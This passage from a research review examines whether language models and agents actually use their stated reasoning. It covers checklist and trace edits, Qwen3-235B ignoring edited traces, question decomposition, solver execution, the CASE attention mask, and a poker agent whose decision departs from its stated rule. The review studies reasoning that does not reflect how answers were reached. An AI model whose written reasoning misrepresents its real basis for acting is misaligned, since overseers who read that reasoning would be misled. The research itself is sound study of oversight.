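In one RiceChem question, students explain why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom, and why the fifth takes much more energy than the fourth. Qwen3-8B marked seven of the eight checklist items True for one student and gave a grade of 7. The experimenters then changed "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy" to False. That left six True items, and the model gave a grade of 6, so this case counts as consistent both times.

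For a second student, the model marked four checklist items True but gave a grade of 6. The reference checklist has only two True items, and when the experimenters substituted it for the model's own, the model changed its grade to 2. Somov and colleagues present this as a successful correction. They write that the original checklist supports a 6, but it supports a 4. The case fails both of their measures under their own formulas.

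The second student's case also shows why these failures are hard to interpret. The model may have miscounted, or it may have graded from its impression of the student's answer.

### What happened after the edits

Across the twelve models, the gap averaged 18 percentage points on RiceChem, 24 on AVeriTeC, 7 on TabFact and 24 on CRUXEval. Somov and colleagues conclude that structures influence the answer but do not reliably determine it.

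However, the gap is an awkward measure. Strong consistency adds a condition to own consistency, so the gap can't be negative, and finding one everywhere means little. Careless mistakes also produce a gap. Suppose a model always works from its structure but applies the rule correctly only with probability p, independently each time. Its own consistency is p and its strong consistency is p², so the gap is p − p². At p = 0.63, that is 23 points, even though the model never bypasses its structure.

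It is more informative to compare how often answers match the original structure with how often they match the edited one:

| Dataset and model | Matches own structure | Matches edited structure | Matches both | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, average of 12 | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC, average of 12 | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 |
| TabFact, Qwen3-8B | 28% | 49% | 19% | 9 |
| CRUXEval, Qwen3-1.7B | 26% | 26% | 13% | 13 |
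| CRUXEval, Qwen3-4B | 48% | 22% | 16% | 32 |
| CRUXEval, Qwen3-8B | 55% | 35% | 30% | 25 |
| CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B | 74% | 16% | 15% | 59 |

On RiceChem, grades matched the edited checklist nearly as often as the original one, so most of that gap seems to come from unreliable counting. The drop on AVeriTeC is larger. On TabFact, the main problem is that most models' answers didn't match their own queries even before any edit.

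CRUXEval gives the clearest evidence of bypassing. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace gives y = 4 and the function returns 8. The experimenters change the trace to y = 7, so a model that works from the trace should answer 14. Qwen3-235B followed edited traces only 16% of the time, although its answers matched its own traces 74% of the time. A model that can work out the result from the code has little need for the trace, and Qwen3-235B was the most accurate model on these programs, at 71%, against 26% for Qwen3-1.7B.

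Model size alone doesn't explain this. Qwen3-8B followed edited traces more often than Qwen3-4B did, and Llama-3.1-70B followed 47% of them. On RiceChem, Qwen3-235B itself followed 83% of the edited checklists.

The AVeriTeC result needs some caution because the measure evidently depends a lot on details of the setup. The paper's first version, which covered eight of the models, put the average AVeriTeC gap at 48 points, twice the later figure. Qwen3-1.7B's gap fell from 62 points in the first version to 17 in the later one.

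### Corrupting and correcting

The experimenters introduced an error when a model's structure was right and replaced the structure with the correct one when it was wrong. Models generally followed the errors more often than the corrections, so Somov and colleagues describe them as easier to disrupt than to correct. The difference was clearest on RiceChem, while the results on AVeriTeC were closer to balanced and those on TabFact varied by model. The Falcon models showed this difference on all three datasets.

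That would make it harder to fix an agent's mistakes by correcting its written reasoning. But corrections and introduced errors apply to different tasks. Corrections happen only where the model has already filled in the structure wrongly, so those tasks are probably harder. A correction can also change several items at once, as it did for the second student, while an introduced error may change only one.

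Bypassing alone would not obviously produce this asymmetry either. A model that graded directly from the student's answer would ignore both kinds of edit. If anything, its grades should match corrections more often, since the student's answer supports them.

### Instructions, training and a tool

Somov and colleagues first tried instructing the models to follow the structure. In one prompt, they warned that the structure might have changed and said it took priority over the original input. In a stronger prompt, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

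On RiceChem, average strong consistency rose from 46% to 48% with either prompt. On AVeriTeC, it rose from 46% to 49% with the first and 51% with the second. The changes varied widely between models. With the stronger prompt, Qwen3-32B rose from 50% to 76% on AVeriTeC, while Qwen3-8B fell from 31% to 21%. Qwen3-235B fell from 10% to 1%, but its accuracy also fell from 40% to zero. A model that gave one of the two verdicts each time would be unlikely to get every one wrong, so it probably stopped answering in a form that the researchers' program could read.

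The prompts didn't help with the CRUXEval traces that Qwen3-235B ignored. It followed 17% with the first prompt and 15% with the second, so it doesn't seem to have ignored them because of ambiguity about which source the experimenters wanted it to use.

Training did more, at least for one model. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Qwen3-8B's strong consistency rose from 52% to 73% on RiceChem, from 19% to 26% on TabFact and from 30% to 37% on CRUXEval, but fell from 31% to 29% on AVeriTeC. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 2 points on RiceChem and 3 on AVeriTeC. Its CRUXEval results varied widely between training runs, mainly because it did not reliably follow the output format.

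Qwen3-8B's gap barely changed on the three datasets where the model improved. On RiceChem, for instance, it went from 11 points to 13. Training made the model's answers match the structure more often both before and after the edit, which is a real improvement that the gap doesn't reflect.

The third remedy used a program instead of the model for the last step. On RiceChem, the model passed its checklist to the program as a list of True and False values, and the program returned the grade. In the eight-model version of the experiment, the gap fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and dataset. The main exceptions were Gemma-2-2B and Falcon-3-3B on RiceChem, where the gaps were 26 and 18 points because small models often failed to write the call to the program correctly.

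The tool makes the final answer depend on whatever the model passes to it, but it doesn't make the structure any more accurate:

| Average accuracy of the 12 models | Model gives the answer | Tool computes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 28% | 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 59% | 50% |
| TabFact | 49% | 28% |
| CRUXEval | 40% | 30% |

Three of the four averages fell. Some of the loss may come from badly formed tool calls, but a model can also answer correctly because it ignores a faulty structure. When it uses the tool, a false entry goes directly into the answer.

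On AVeriTeC, the structure seems to be part of the problem. Eleven of the models averaged 82% when they judged claims without a checklist and 61% with one. The instructions require the model to base its verdict on the checklist and come with worked examples, but they don't state how to combine the answers. A "yes" can count for or against a claim depending on the question. If the fixed rule handles this badly, some answers that count as unfaithful may be better judged than the rule's verdicts.

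### Failing to compute or not using the structure

Somov and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. The models may have trouble computing the answer from the structure, or they may bypass the structure and answer from the original input or from memory. The researchers favor the first explanation because the tool helped much more than the instructions did.

This inference is weak because the tool removes both problems. A program that receives only a list of True and False values counts correctly and has no access to the student's answer, so the gap should close whichever explanation is right.

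A better test would show the model only the structure, so it has nothing else to answer from. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. They told models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria, without showing the responses. The rule was to declare a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When the criteria conflicted, the model had to answer that the winner was undetermined.

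With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B broke this rule in 26% of 1,345 conflicts. The rate ranged from 9% to 81% across the six models tested, though all of them handled clear winners and exact ties perfectly. When the models chose the same response regardless of order, they always chose the one that won on more criteria, a method the instructions prohibited. The models had no responses to read, so they can't have bypassed the structure in favor of the text and must have failed to apply the rule itself.

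Pan and colleagues then tested three models, including Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, and the models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Some of the failures in *Breaking the Chain* may therefore come from switching reasoning off, and newer reasoning models would probably do much better on steps like adding up a checklist.

Splitting a model's reasoning into factual, conceptual and procedural steps wouldn't necessarily make it less likely to bypass those steps when it answers. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in an ordinary chain of thought, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. For Gemma-2-9B, the corrupted step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K's school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and 40.9% on the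 difficult problems in BIG-Bench Hard.

The kind of edit doesn't explain this pattern, because changes to numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic but 3.9% of the time on GSM8K. Jia and Mu conclude that models ignore their written steps on easy tasks and follow them more on hard ones.

A language model judged that Gemma had ignored the error and continued its original reasoning in 94.5% of the GSM8K cases. This figure probably understates how much the steps matter, because Gemma could redo the calculation as it continued without mentioning the error. The distinction between silent and explicit correction also depended heavily on the judge's instructions, but the rate of wrong answers did not.

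Both explanations therefore seem right, but for different tasks. Counting True items is easy and grading the chemistry answers is hard (the models averaged 28% accuracy), so a capable model can use the checklist and has reason to. With a short Python function, a strong model can work out the answer more easily from the code than from the trace. Models seem to rely on a structure most when its rule is simple and the answer is hard to reach any other way.

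### Labeled fields and free text

*Breaking the Chain* doesn't compare structured reasoning with ordinary reasoning, but *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* comes closer to doing so. In its main experiments, models wrote numbered steps with fields labeled Subgoal, Reasoning and Result. In a further experiment on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B wrote its reasoning with no required format, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then divided the text into steps.

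DeepSeek V4 Pro also identified which earlier steps each step logically needed. The researchers then hid some of the earlier steps and measured how much Qwen3-30B's predictions changed. D₁ is the change from hiding the steps that were not needed, and D₂ is the further change from hiding the needed ones as well. Then

Unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

A high score means that much of the model's dependence on its earlier text is on steps that shouldn't matter. The score can cover the final answer alone or the whole chain.

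| Unfaithfulness of Qwen3-30B on MATH | Labeled fields | Free format |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Whole chain | 17.7% | 27.8% |
| Final answer, with a hint the model had to conceal | 5.0% | 18.5% |

Reasoning in labeled fields scored lower in every row, and the differences are far larger than the standard errors, all below one point. In the third row, the researchers told the model that an expert agreed with its original answer and instructed it not to mention this. Answer unfaithfulness rose by about 2 points with the fields and 9 without them.

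This is the most encouraging evidence so far that a prescribed format might make reasoning more faithful. But the researchers ran the free-format experiment to check that their measure still worked, and they don't test the effect of the format. The two columns also cover somewhat different sets of questions, though the labeled format scored about the same on another selection of MATH responses (2.8% for the answer and 19.2% for the whole chain).

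The division into steps is a more serious problem. With labeled fields, the model marks its own steps and states a result for each, but with free text, DeepSeek V4 Pro has to infer where each step ends and which earlier results the next one uses. If it misses a real dependency, the formula counts that dependency as unfaithful, so messier text could score worse even if the reasoning is the same. Replacing the model that identified the dependencies changed the labeled format's scores only slightly, but this doesn't test the division of free text.

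The measure also can't detect the bypassing that CRUXEval revealed. Qwen3-30B could see the question in every comparison, so an answer that came straight from the question would add nothing to D₁. If a model didn't use its steps, D₁ and D₂ would both be close to zero and their ratio would mean very little. The lower scores suggest that, to whatever extent the answer depends on the steps, it depends on the right ones.

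### From checklists to layers

Factual, conceptual and procedural layers lack the fixed rule that made these edits easy to score. If an edit changes element 95 in the factual layer from "1 TB" to "16 GB", the agent shouldn't click it to filter by disk size, but the edit doesn't determine what the agent should do instead. It might look for another filter, scroll or search again.

Swapping two element numbers could give a sharper prediction. Suppose the sidebar lists "1 TB" as element 95 and "2 TB" as element 96, and the edited factual layer reverses them. An agent trying to select "1 TB" should click 96 if it works from the layer and 95 if it works from the page. An ideal agent would notice the conflict and click 95, so the swap measures reliance on the layer, not good behavior. The same is true of the Python traces, where the code showed that the edited value was wrong.

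Even accurate layers may not determine what the agent should do. Suppose they correctly state that one laptop is cheaper and another has a better screen, but the user hasn't said which matters more. The agent has to supply a preference that appears in none of the layers, and better reasoning can't recover it. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model than those in *Breaking the Chain*. When the instructions didn't say how to weigh conflicting criteria, it chose a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

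The computing problem should be smaller for a web agent, since many of its single clicks require little computation. But the page stays visible and the task is easy, and under those conditions the other models tended not to use their written steps. This evidence suggests that an agent's single clicks depend less on its factual layer than a chemistry grade depends on a checklist.

One experiment on agents suggests the opposite. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The researchers gave a model a plausible but wrong reason for choosing the worse action. The original model followed it 81.75% of the time, even though no fixed rule connected the reason to the action. After training to judge actions critically, the model did so 28.25% of the time. The trained model chose correctly 86.5% of the time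 with its own reasoning and 80.75% without any, so its reasoning still helped somewhat.

However, the wrong reason argued directly for one action, which makes it more like the layered agent's Final Action Summary than its factual layer.

A test of the factual layer itself would also need to control for the disruption that any edit causes. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this for a system that decides whether to intervene or abstain. It replaces part of the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, so that a change in the decision would reflect the missing content rather than the broken format. With this control, the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest effect on the decision.

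## Can a model be made to rely on its stated steps?

When a model gives its answer, it can usually read both the question and its own reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* defines the two extremes of what it might do with them. If q is the question, s is the written step and A(q, s) is the answer, then

Stepwise reasoning: A(q, s) is the answer that s implies, whatever q is.

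Skip-step reasoning: A(q, s) is the answer that q implies, whatever s is.

In the editing experiments, most models relied partly on their stated steps. Researchers have tried several ways to make models rely on them more. These methods differ mainly in how much they still allow a model to answer directly from the question.

### Asking for necessary steps

The simplest method is to ask. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried this with DeepSeek-V3.2, which had to reason step by step and then label film reviews as positive or negative. To find out how many of its steps were necessary, they split the reasoning into sentences, removed one at a time, and asked for the label again with the review and the remaining sentences in view. For reasoning with n sentences,

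Necessity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[y₋ᵢ ≠ y],

where y is the original label and y₋ᵢ is the label without sentence i.

They then told the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. On 100 reviews, necessity was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% for the ordinary prompt. This difference means little, since the ordinary prompt's score ranged from 10.8% to 14.1% across the study. The model also wrote 17.6 sentences per review instead of 12.3, so the number of necessary sentences rose from roughly 1.7 to 2.7. Even if that increase is real, the model added about four unnecessary sentences for each necessary one.

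Another prompt, which asked the model to go through the signs of sentiment one by one, raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Some of the rise may reflect uncertainty rather than reliance on the stated steps, because a nearly undecided model changes its label more easily.

Low necessity doesn't prove that a model ignores its reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of school arithmetic problems with a chain of thought and 2% without one, yet removing a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The model needed the text but rarely depended on any single sentence, probably because later sentences repeat earlier results. Two complete routes to the answer are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact. This contradicts Basu and Chakraborty's argument that redundancy can't explain the lowest scores because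 a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 independent routes.

One proposed way to make a model rely on its steps is a form of reinforcement learning that drops a random step and rewards the model if its answer changes. A stricter version also sets a minimum for V, the average difference between the model's answer probabilities with and without the dropped step. Both versions were tested on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 200 arithmetic problems. The stricter version earned an average reward of −0.13, against −0.34 for training that rewarded only correct answers, but the necessity of the steps was not measured afterwards.

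The reported value of V stayed at 0.0000035, so dropping a step barely affected the answer. V only had to be at least −0.05, and it can't be negative, so the constraint had no effect. Another weakness is that a model could earn the reward by becoming easy to confuse.

Basu and Chakraborty also claim that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems makes models rely on their steps. Their best example is OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a necessity of 88% on film reviews. But when they gave o4-mini a review with just one of its sentences, it repeated its original label only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between two labels would match about half the time, so most of its replies were probably blank or unreadable, which may also explain the 88%. They also cite the opposite result from *RFEval* (2026), where rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. That benchmark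 counts reasoning as faithful if it agrees with the answer both before and after an edit, and if the edit changes the position taken in the reasoning or the answer.

### Answering parts of the question separately

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried hiding the main question from the model while it answered smaller ones. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes two questions, one about when each band formed. It answers each in a fresh context that contains neither the main question nor the answer options. It then sees the main question again with the dates 1996 and 2004, and answers yes.

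They compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate version, in which the model wrote the same kind of sub-questions and answers in a single context. They tested an early model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| | Ordinary chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
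| Answers that change after an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate contexts did best on all three tests of faithfulness, which makes this the strongest early evidence that decomposition can help. The suggestion test is the most convincing because a model asked only when Paramore formed can't slant the date toward an answer it hasn't seen. The final step still includes the main question, though, so the model can still bypass the earlier steps, although it has less opportunity to.

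The sub-question format did much less when the model worked in a single context. The model was no more sensitive to cuts in its reasoning than with an ordinary chain of thought, and it was more vulnerable to suggestions. Inserted errors were more damaging, but this may be partly because of where they fell. A wrong date in a short factual answer can reverse the conclusion, while a mistake in a paragraph of ordinary reasoning may concern something minor. A layered chain of thought resembles this single-context version because the agent can see the page and the task while writing every layer.

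Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% with examples but no reasoning, so the method kept only a third of the accuracy gained from an ordinary chain of thought. Some of the model's sub-questions made no sense without the main question, and it sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them. Another test, in which the correct option was always "A" in the examples, showed no clear difference between the methods. There doesn't seem to be a replication on newer models, which might write better sub-questions and lose less accuracy.

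### Letting a program compute the answer

If a separate program computes the final answer from a model's stated steps, the model can't bypass those steps at that stage. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each question into a mixture of English comments and code, which a separate solver ran. Given a parking lot with 3 cars and 2 more arriving, the model writes Python that stores both numbers and adds them, and the interpreter returns 5. If someone changes the 2 to a 4 in the code, the answer must be 7.

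The guarantee covers only the step from code to answer. Lyu and colleagues say that the translation from question to code remains opaque. If the model's answer is already fixed, perhaps by a hint in the question, the model could write a program that produces that answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover the English comments, because the solver ignores them and nothing forces them to match the code. Removing all the comments from the prompt made little difference to accuracy on three of four datasets, but sharply reduced it on the fourth, a set of puzzles about family relationships.

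Running the code does not make the claims in it true, either. In one example, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its reasoning included the false claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. On StrategyQA, whose questions depend on general knowledge, human raters judged only 66.7% of the reasoning chains behind correct answers to be completely correct, though the raters were sometimes too strict.

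Other solver-based systems have the same gap. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes its reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful as long as the model formulates the problem correctly. In the causal sense, the reasoning is faithful even when the formulation is wrong, but the answer is then likely to be wrong. *SymbolLKG* (2026) has the model revise its code in response to error messages, which catches programs that don't run but misses those that run but describe a different problem.

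Lyu and colleagues found that using the solver often improved accuracy too. With OpenAI's Codex, accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 63.3% with an ordinary chain of thought to 72.3%. The score fell by 50.8 points when the model, instead of the solver, had to work out the result of its program. But on StrategyQA the method did worse than an ordinary chain of thought, scoring 63.0% against 72.5%, partly because Codex made syntax errors in an unfamiliar programming language.

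The solver also didn't help on a robot planning task, where accuracy was 2.9 points higher without it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that each step of the written plan already corresponded to one action, which left the solver little to compute. A web agent's procedural layer is similar, since its steps also tend to correspond to single actions.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, replaced the program with a graph. For arithmetic, each node is either a number from the problem or an operation on earlier nodes, and a program computes them in order. The researchers trained four small models, first to imitate reference graphs and then through reinforcement learning. They required every arithmetic reference graph to end in an operation, since a graph that ended in a plain number could state the right answer without using its other nodes. (A model could still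 get around this by adding zero to an answer it already had.)

On four of five datasets, executed graphs scored higher on average than every kind of free-form reasoning tested. On the fifth, a set of competition problems called MATH, they scored 19%, compared with 61% for models trained to reason freely with reinforcement learning. Senatorov and colleagues suspect that the free-form models had memorized solutions. Many competition problems are also hard to express as a short chain of arithmetic.

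In a further experiment, the models wrote their own answer after the graph, and the researchers edited the graph to see whether the answer changed to match. Strong consistency requires the answer to match the graph both before and after the edit. On MATH, it rose from 21% after imitation to 40% after reinforcement learning. On iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems, it rose from 44% to 48%. These results are modest, given that training directly rewarded agreement between graph and answer. They are a reason to use the program's output, as Somov and colleagues' tool did, rather than the model's own answer.

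Strong consistency was exactly zero on one dataset, for which Senatorov and colleagues redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GSM8K problems so that the familiar answers became wrong. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result 44.3% of the time, but its own answers were right only 0.2% of the time and matched the answer to the original problem 42.0% of the time.

The researchers conclude that the model recalled memorized answers. The model might instead have used its graph but applied ordinary arithmetic, which would also produce the original answer whenever the graph was correct. That would explain why 42.0% is so close to 44.3%. Recomputing the graphs with ordinary arithmetic, before and after each edit, would help distinguish the two explanations.

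### Hiding the question from the answer

Some training for "faithfulness" does not try to stop a model from answering directly from the question. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness from "observable" faithfulness, which means that the reasoning is valid, based on evidence and consistent with the answer. Its method trains for the observable kind by rewarding correct answers and signs of orderly reasoning in the model's hidden states. A model could earn both rewards without relying on its stated steps.

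Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, do target the direct route, with a combination of training and masking. They train a model on four kinds of example:

- a question, ordinary reasoning and the right answer;
- the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, followed by that answer;
- the question with a false hint added, followed by the ordinary reasoning and the right answer;
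- the ordinary reasoning and the right answer, with the question removed.

In the last three, training adjusts only how the model answers, so it doesn't learn to write the misleading reasoning itself.

The mask applies when the trained model is in use, and it changes the attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token. If Aᵢⱼ is the score that token i gives to token j, the weight is

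αᵢⱼ = exp(Aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Aᵢₖ).

CASE sets the attention score Aᵢⱼ to −∞ whenever token i belongs to the answer and token j to the question, which makes the attention weight zero. The model can attend to the question while it reasons but not while it answers. It can still attend to the options in a multiple-choice question. For true-or-false questions, the mask hides only 80% of the question, since the model must be able to identify the statement it is judging.

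These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on StrategyQA:

| | ARC-Challenge, original model | ARC-Challenge, CASE | StrategyQA, original model | StrategyQA, CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 86.8% | 60.8% | 76.6% |
| Answer changes when dots replace the reasoning | 13.6% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 93.0% |
| Answer changes when the reasoning supports another answer | 97.2% | 98.4% | 61.2% | 83.4% |
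| Answer changes when only the question changes (lower is better) | 32.4% | 0.8% | 38.2% | 48.0% |

Across three models and four datasets, CASE's overall faithfulness score was on average 37% higher than the best competing method's for each model and dataset. Average accuracy was about the same, at 74.9% against 74.8%. Most of the gain in faithfulness comes from the mask. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's overall faithfulness score was 0.30 originally, 0.32 with the training alone, 0.63 with the mask alone and 0.65 with both. The training may mainly protect accuracy, which was 84.4% with the mask alone.

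The mask produces some of these improvements almost automatically. If the question is hidden and the reasoning is replaced with a row of dots, the model sees only the answer options, so its answer will often change. This confirms that the mask stops the model from answering directly from the question, but doesn't show that the model has learned to rely on its reasoning.

Information can also reach the answer through the hidden states for the reasoning. The model computes these states while it can see the question, so they can carry information that the written words don't contain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count that information as part of the reasoning, but a reader can't see it.

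On StrategyQA, changing the question changed 65% of Llama's answers, even though the mask hid the whole question and the written reasoning stayed the same. Random guessing between true and false would change only about half. Unless many answers were unreadable, the question was probably still influencing the answers through the hidden states.

Deleting the question and giving the model only its written reasoning would close this route as well. Wang and colleagues tried this with the trained Llama model, which scored 93.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, compared with 94.4% with the mask. The written reasoning therefore seems to have contained nearly everything the model needed.

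They report much lower faithfulness for this version, but the scores are hard to believe. In tests meant to remove the question and replace the reasoning with dots, the model still repeated its original answer 63% of the time, compared with about 25% expected from guessing among four options. The question may have been left in by mistake.

CASE took 4.6 seconds per question on ARC-Easy, compared with 3.1 for the original model. It also requires access to the model's internals, so people can't apply it to a commercial model through its public interface.

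### Applying these methods to the three layers

Nobody seems to have tried any of these methods on factual, conceptual and procedural layers, so we can only infer how they would work there. Asking an agent to justify each layer would probably make the layers longer and leave the agent just as free to base its click on the page instead of the layers.

With separate contexts, one copy of the model could read the page and write the factual layer, and another could use those facts to write the conceptual layer. A third would choose the action, given the task and both layers but not the page. The page could then affect the action only through the written layers, but the agent could never click an element missing from the factual layer.

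The copy that reads the page would also need guidance about what to describe. The planning copy could send it general questions, such as "Which elements narrow the search results?" A question as specific as "Which element selects a 1 TB disk?" would leave the whole decision to the copy that reads the page.

Execution suits the factual layer best, because a program could copy element numbers and names straight from the accessibility tree without a model translating them. The procedural layer could be a short query, such as "click the link named '1 TB' among the disk-size filters", which the program would resolve to element 95. The conceptual layer would still depend on a translation with no guarantee, because a model has to decide that those links filter by disk size, and if it is wrong, the program will still follow the query and click the wrong element.

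A mask would have to hide the page from the whole procedural layer, not just from the final command, because the agent could otherwise write the Final Action Summary directly from the page. Even then, the factual layer's hidden states might carry page details that the agent never wrote down, which is a reason to prefer separate contexts that pass on only text.

Training like CASE's could use the swap of elements 95 and 96 to teach the agent to follow its factual layer. The agent would then also learn to trust a false layer over the page, so a program should check the layer before the agent acts on it.

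## Do agents act on the reasoning they state?

A model that answers a question is finished once it states its conclusion, but an agent still has to act on it. Suppose a web agent has to pick the filter for a 1 TB disk and describes the available filters correctly. It can still draw the wrong conclusion and write that it will click "2 TB", which a careful reader of the reasoning could notice. It can also correctly write "1 TB" but click the link below it, which a reader could notice only by comparing the reasoning with the actual clicks.

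Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the two gaps separately in Texas Hold'em poker. Poker suits this because a program can estimate a hand's strength and compute a reference action for every decision. On most web pages, nobody can say as precisely what the agent should have concluded.

### Four labeled lines

At each turn, Wang's agents wrote four labeled lines, EQUITY, POT_ODDS, RULE and DECISION, and then a command that the simulator carried out. Equity is the share of the pot that a hand wins on average. Pot odds are the price of staying in. If the pot holds P chips, calling (matching the current bet) costs C and the equity is E, then the expected profit from calling, ignoring later bets, is

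E(P + C) − C,

which is positive when E > C/(P + C). The right-hand side is the pot odds.

In one logged hand, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the following:

| Line | What the agent wrote | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| EQUITY | 0.42 | Whether 500 simulated deals give a similar value |
| POT_ODDS | 0.167 | Whether the bet and the pot give this ratio |
| RULE | Fold below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, otherwise call | Whether it matches the instructions |
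| DECISION | Call | Whether it follows from the three lines above |

Pot odds of 0.167 could mean paying 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50. With equity of 0.42, calling would then earn 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average, so folding would be a mistake. The rule requires a raise whenever equity is above 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. The agent's equity was far above that, but it called, explaining after the DECISION line that the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

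The action matched the decision, but the decision didn't follow from the rule. Haiku failed to carry out its stated decision in only 0.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and 1.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

These rates depend heavily on the label. When Wang ignored it and used a program to guess the decision from phrases such as "should raise" in the agent's free text, Haiku seemed to contradict itself 26.4% of the time. The program used the last such phrase it found, which was often an option the agent had mentioned and rejected. Haiku's rates with and without the label seem to come from different runs, since their published error margins imply about 1,900 decisions for the first and 200 for the second. But Gemini's rates fit a single run, and the gap was about as large (1.8% with the label and 22.0% without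 it).

A low mismatch rate is also easy to achieve here because the agent writes "call" and then, almost immediately, a command containing the same word. It only has to copy its last line, much as the layered web agent can copy its Final Action Summary.

### Where the decisions went wrong

Haiku's decisions matched the reference action 62.1% of the time. Wang sorted the errors with readable labels by cause, and did the same for DeepSeek-Reasoner:

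| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with all four lines readable | 653 | 466 |
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Stated rule misapplied to reasonable estimates | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to the threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

A third of Haiku's errors were therefore like the logged hand. DeepSeek-Reasoner made far fewer of these, perhaps because it had already worked through the comparison in its separate chain of thought. (Only 62% of its responses included the labeled lines, so its figures are less certain.)

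Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would err in both directions, so hedging must be overriding the rule. The logged explanation supports this, but the percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. Raising is the boldest action available, so whenever the rule requires a raise, every departure from it is cautious. The rule also requires a raise very often. If no one has bet, staying in costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05, and an ordinary check (declining to bet) counts as a cautious misapplication. To interpret the 99.5%, we would need to know how often the rule called for a raise.

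It's also debatable whether the logged hand is unfaithful. Wang's prompt supplied the RULE line word for word, so the agent was restating an instruction rather than its own view of poker. The pot odds show that calling beats folding, but not that raising beats calling, and with 42% equity against several opponents a call may be reasonable. The agent also gave its reason, in a remark at the end because the format had no place for it. It seems to have acted on a judgment about what the hand was worth, which is closer to conceptual knowledge than to anything in the four lines.

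Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without qualitative caveats, and to raise "even with a weak-looking hand". Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. This is a large effect for a small change to the instructions, but nearly all the misapplications were failures to raise, so an instruction that only made the agent raise more often would have reduced them too.

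Wang needed the labels to distinguish a bad equity estimate from a misapplied rule, but they helped much less with the decisions. Haiku's stated equity was off by more than 0.15 in almost a third of cases. With the labels, it agreed with the reference 62.1% of the time, hardly more than the 61.0% with an ordinary chain of thought. The two figures come from different tables of players, so the comparison could miss a small benefit or harm. When Haiku was given the rule but not allowed to write any reasoning, agreement was 54.6%, which suggests that writing something mattered more than knowing the rule.

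None of this shows that the agent used its EQUITY line to choose an action. A direct test would change that line's value from 0.42 to 0.10 and see whether the agent folds, but Wang didn't make such edits.

### Giving an agent another history's reasoning

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did intervene on an agent's reasoning. Their agent worked in a small file system with three log files. It had to move every unlocked log file to an archive and never touch a locked one. Background events sometimes toggled a lock, and the agent saw which file had changed but not whether that file was now locked. It could always work this out from the history in its prompt.

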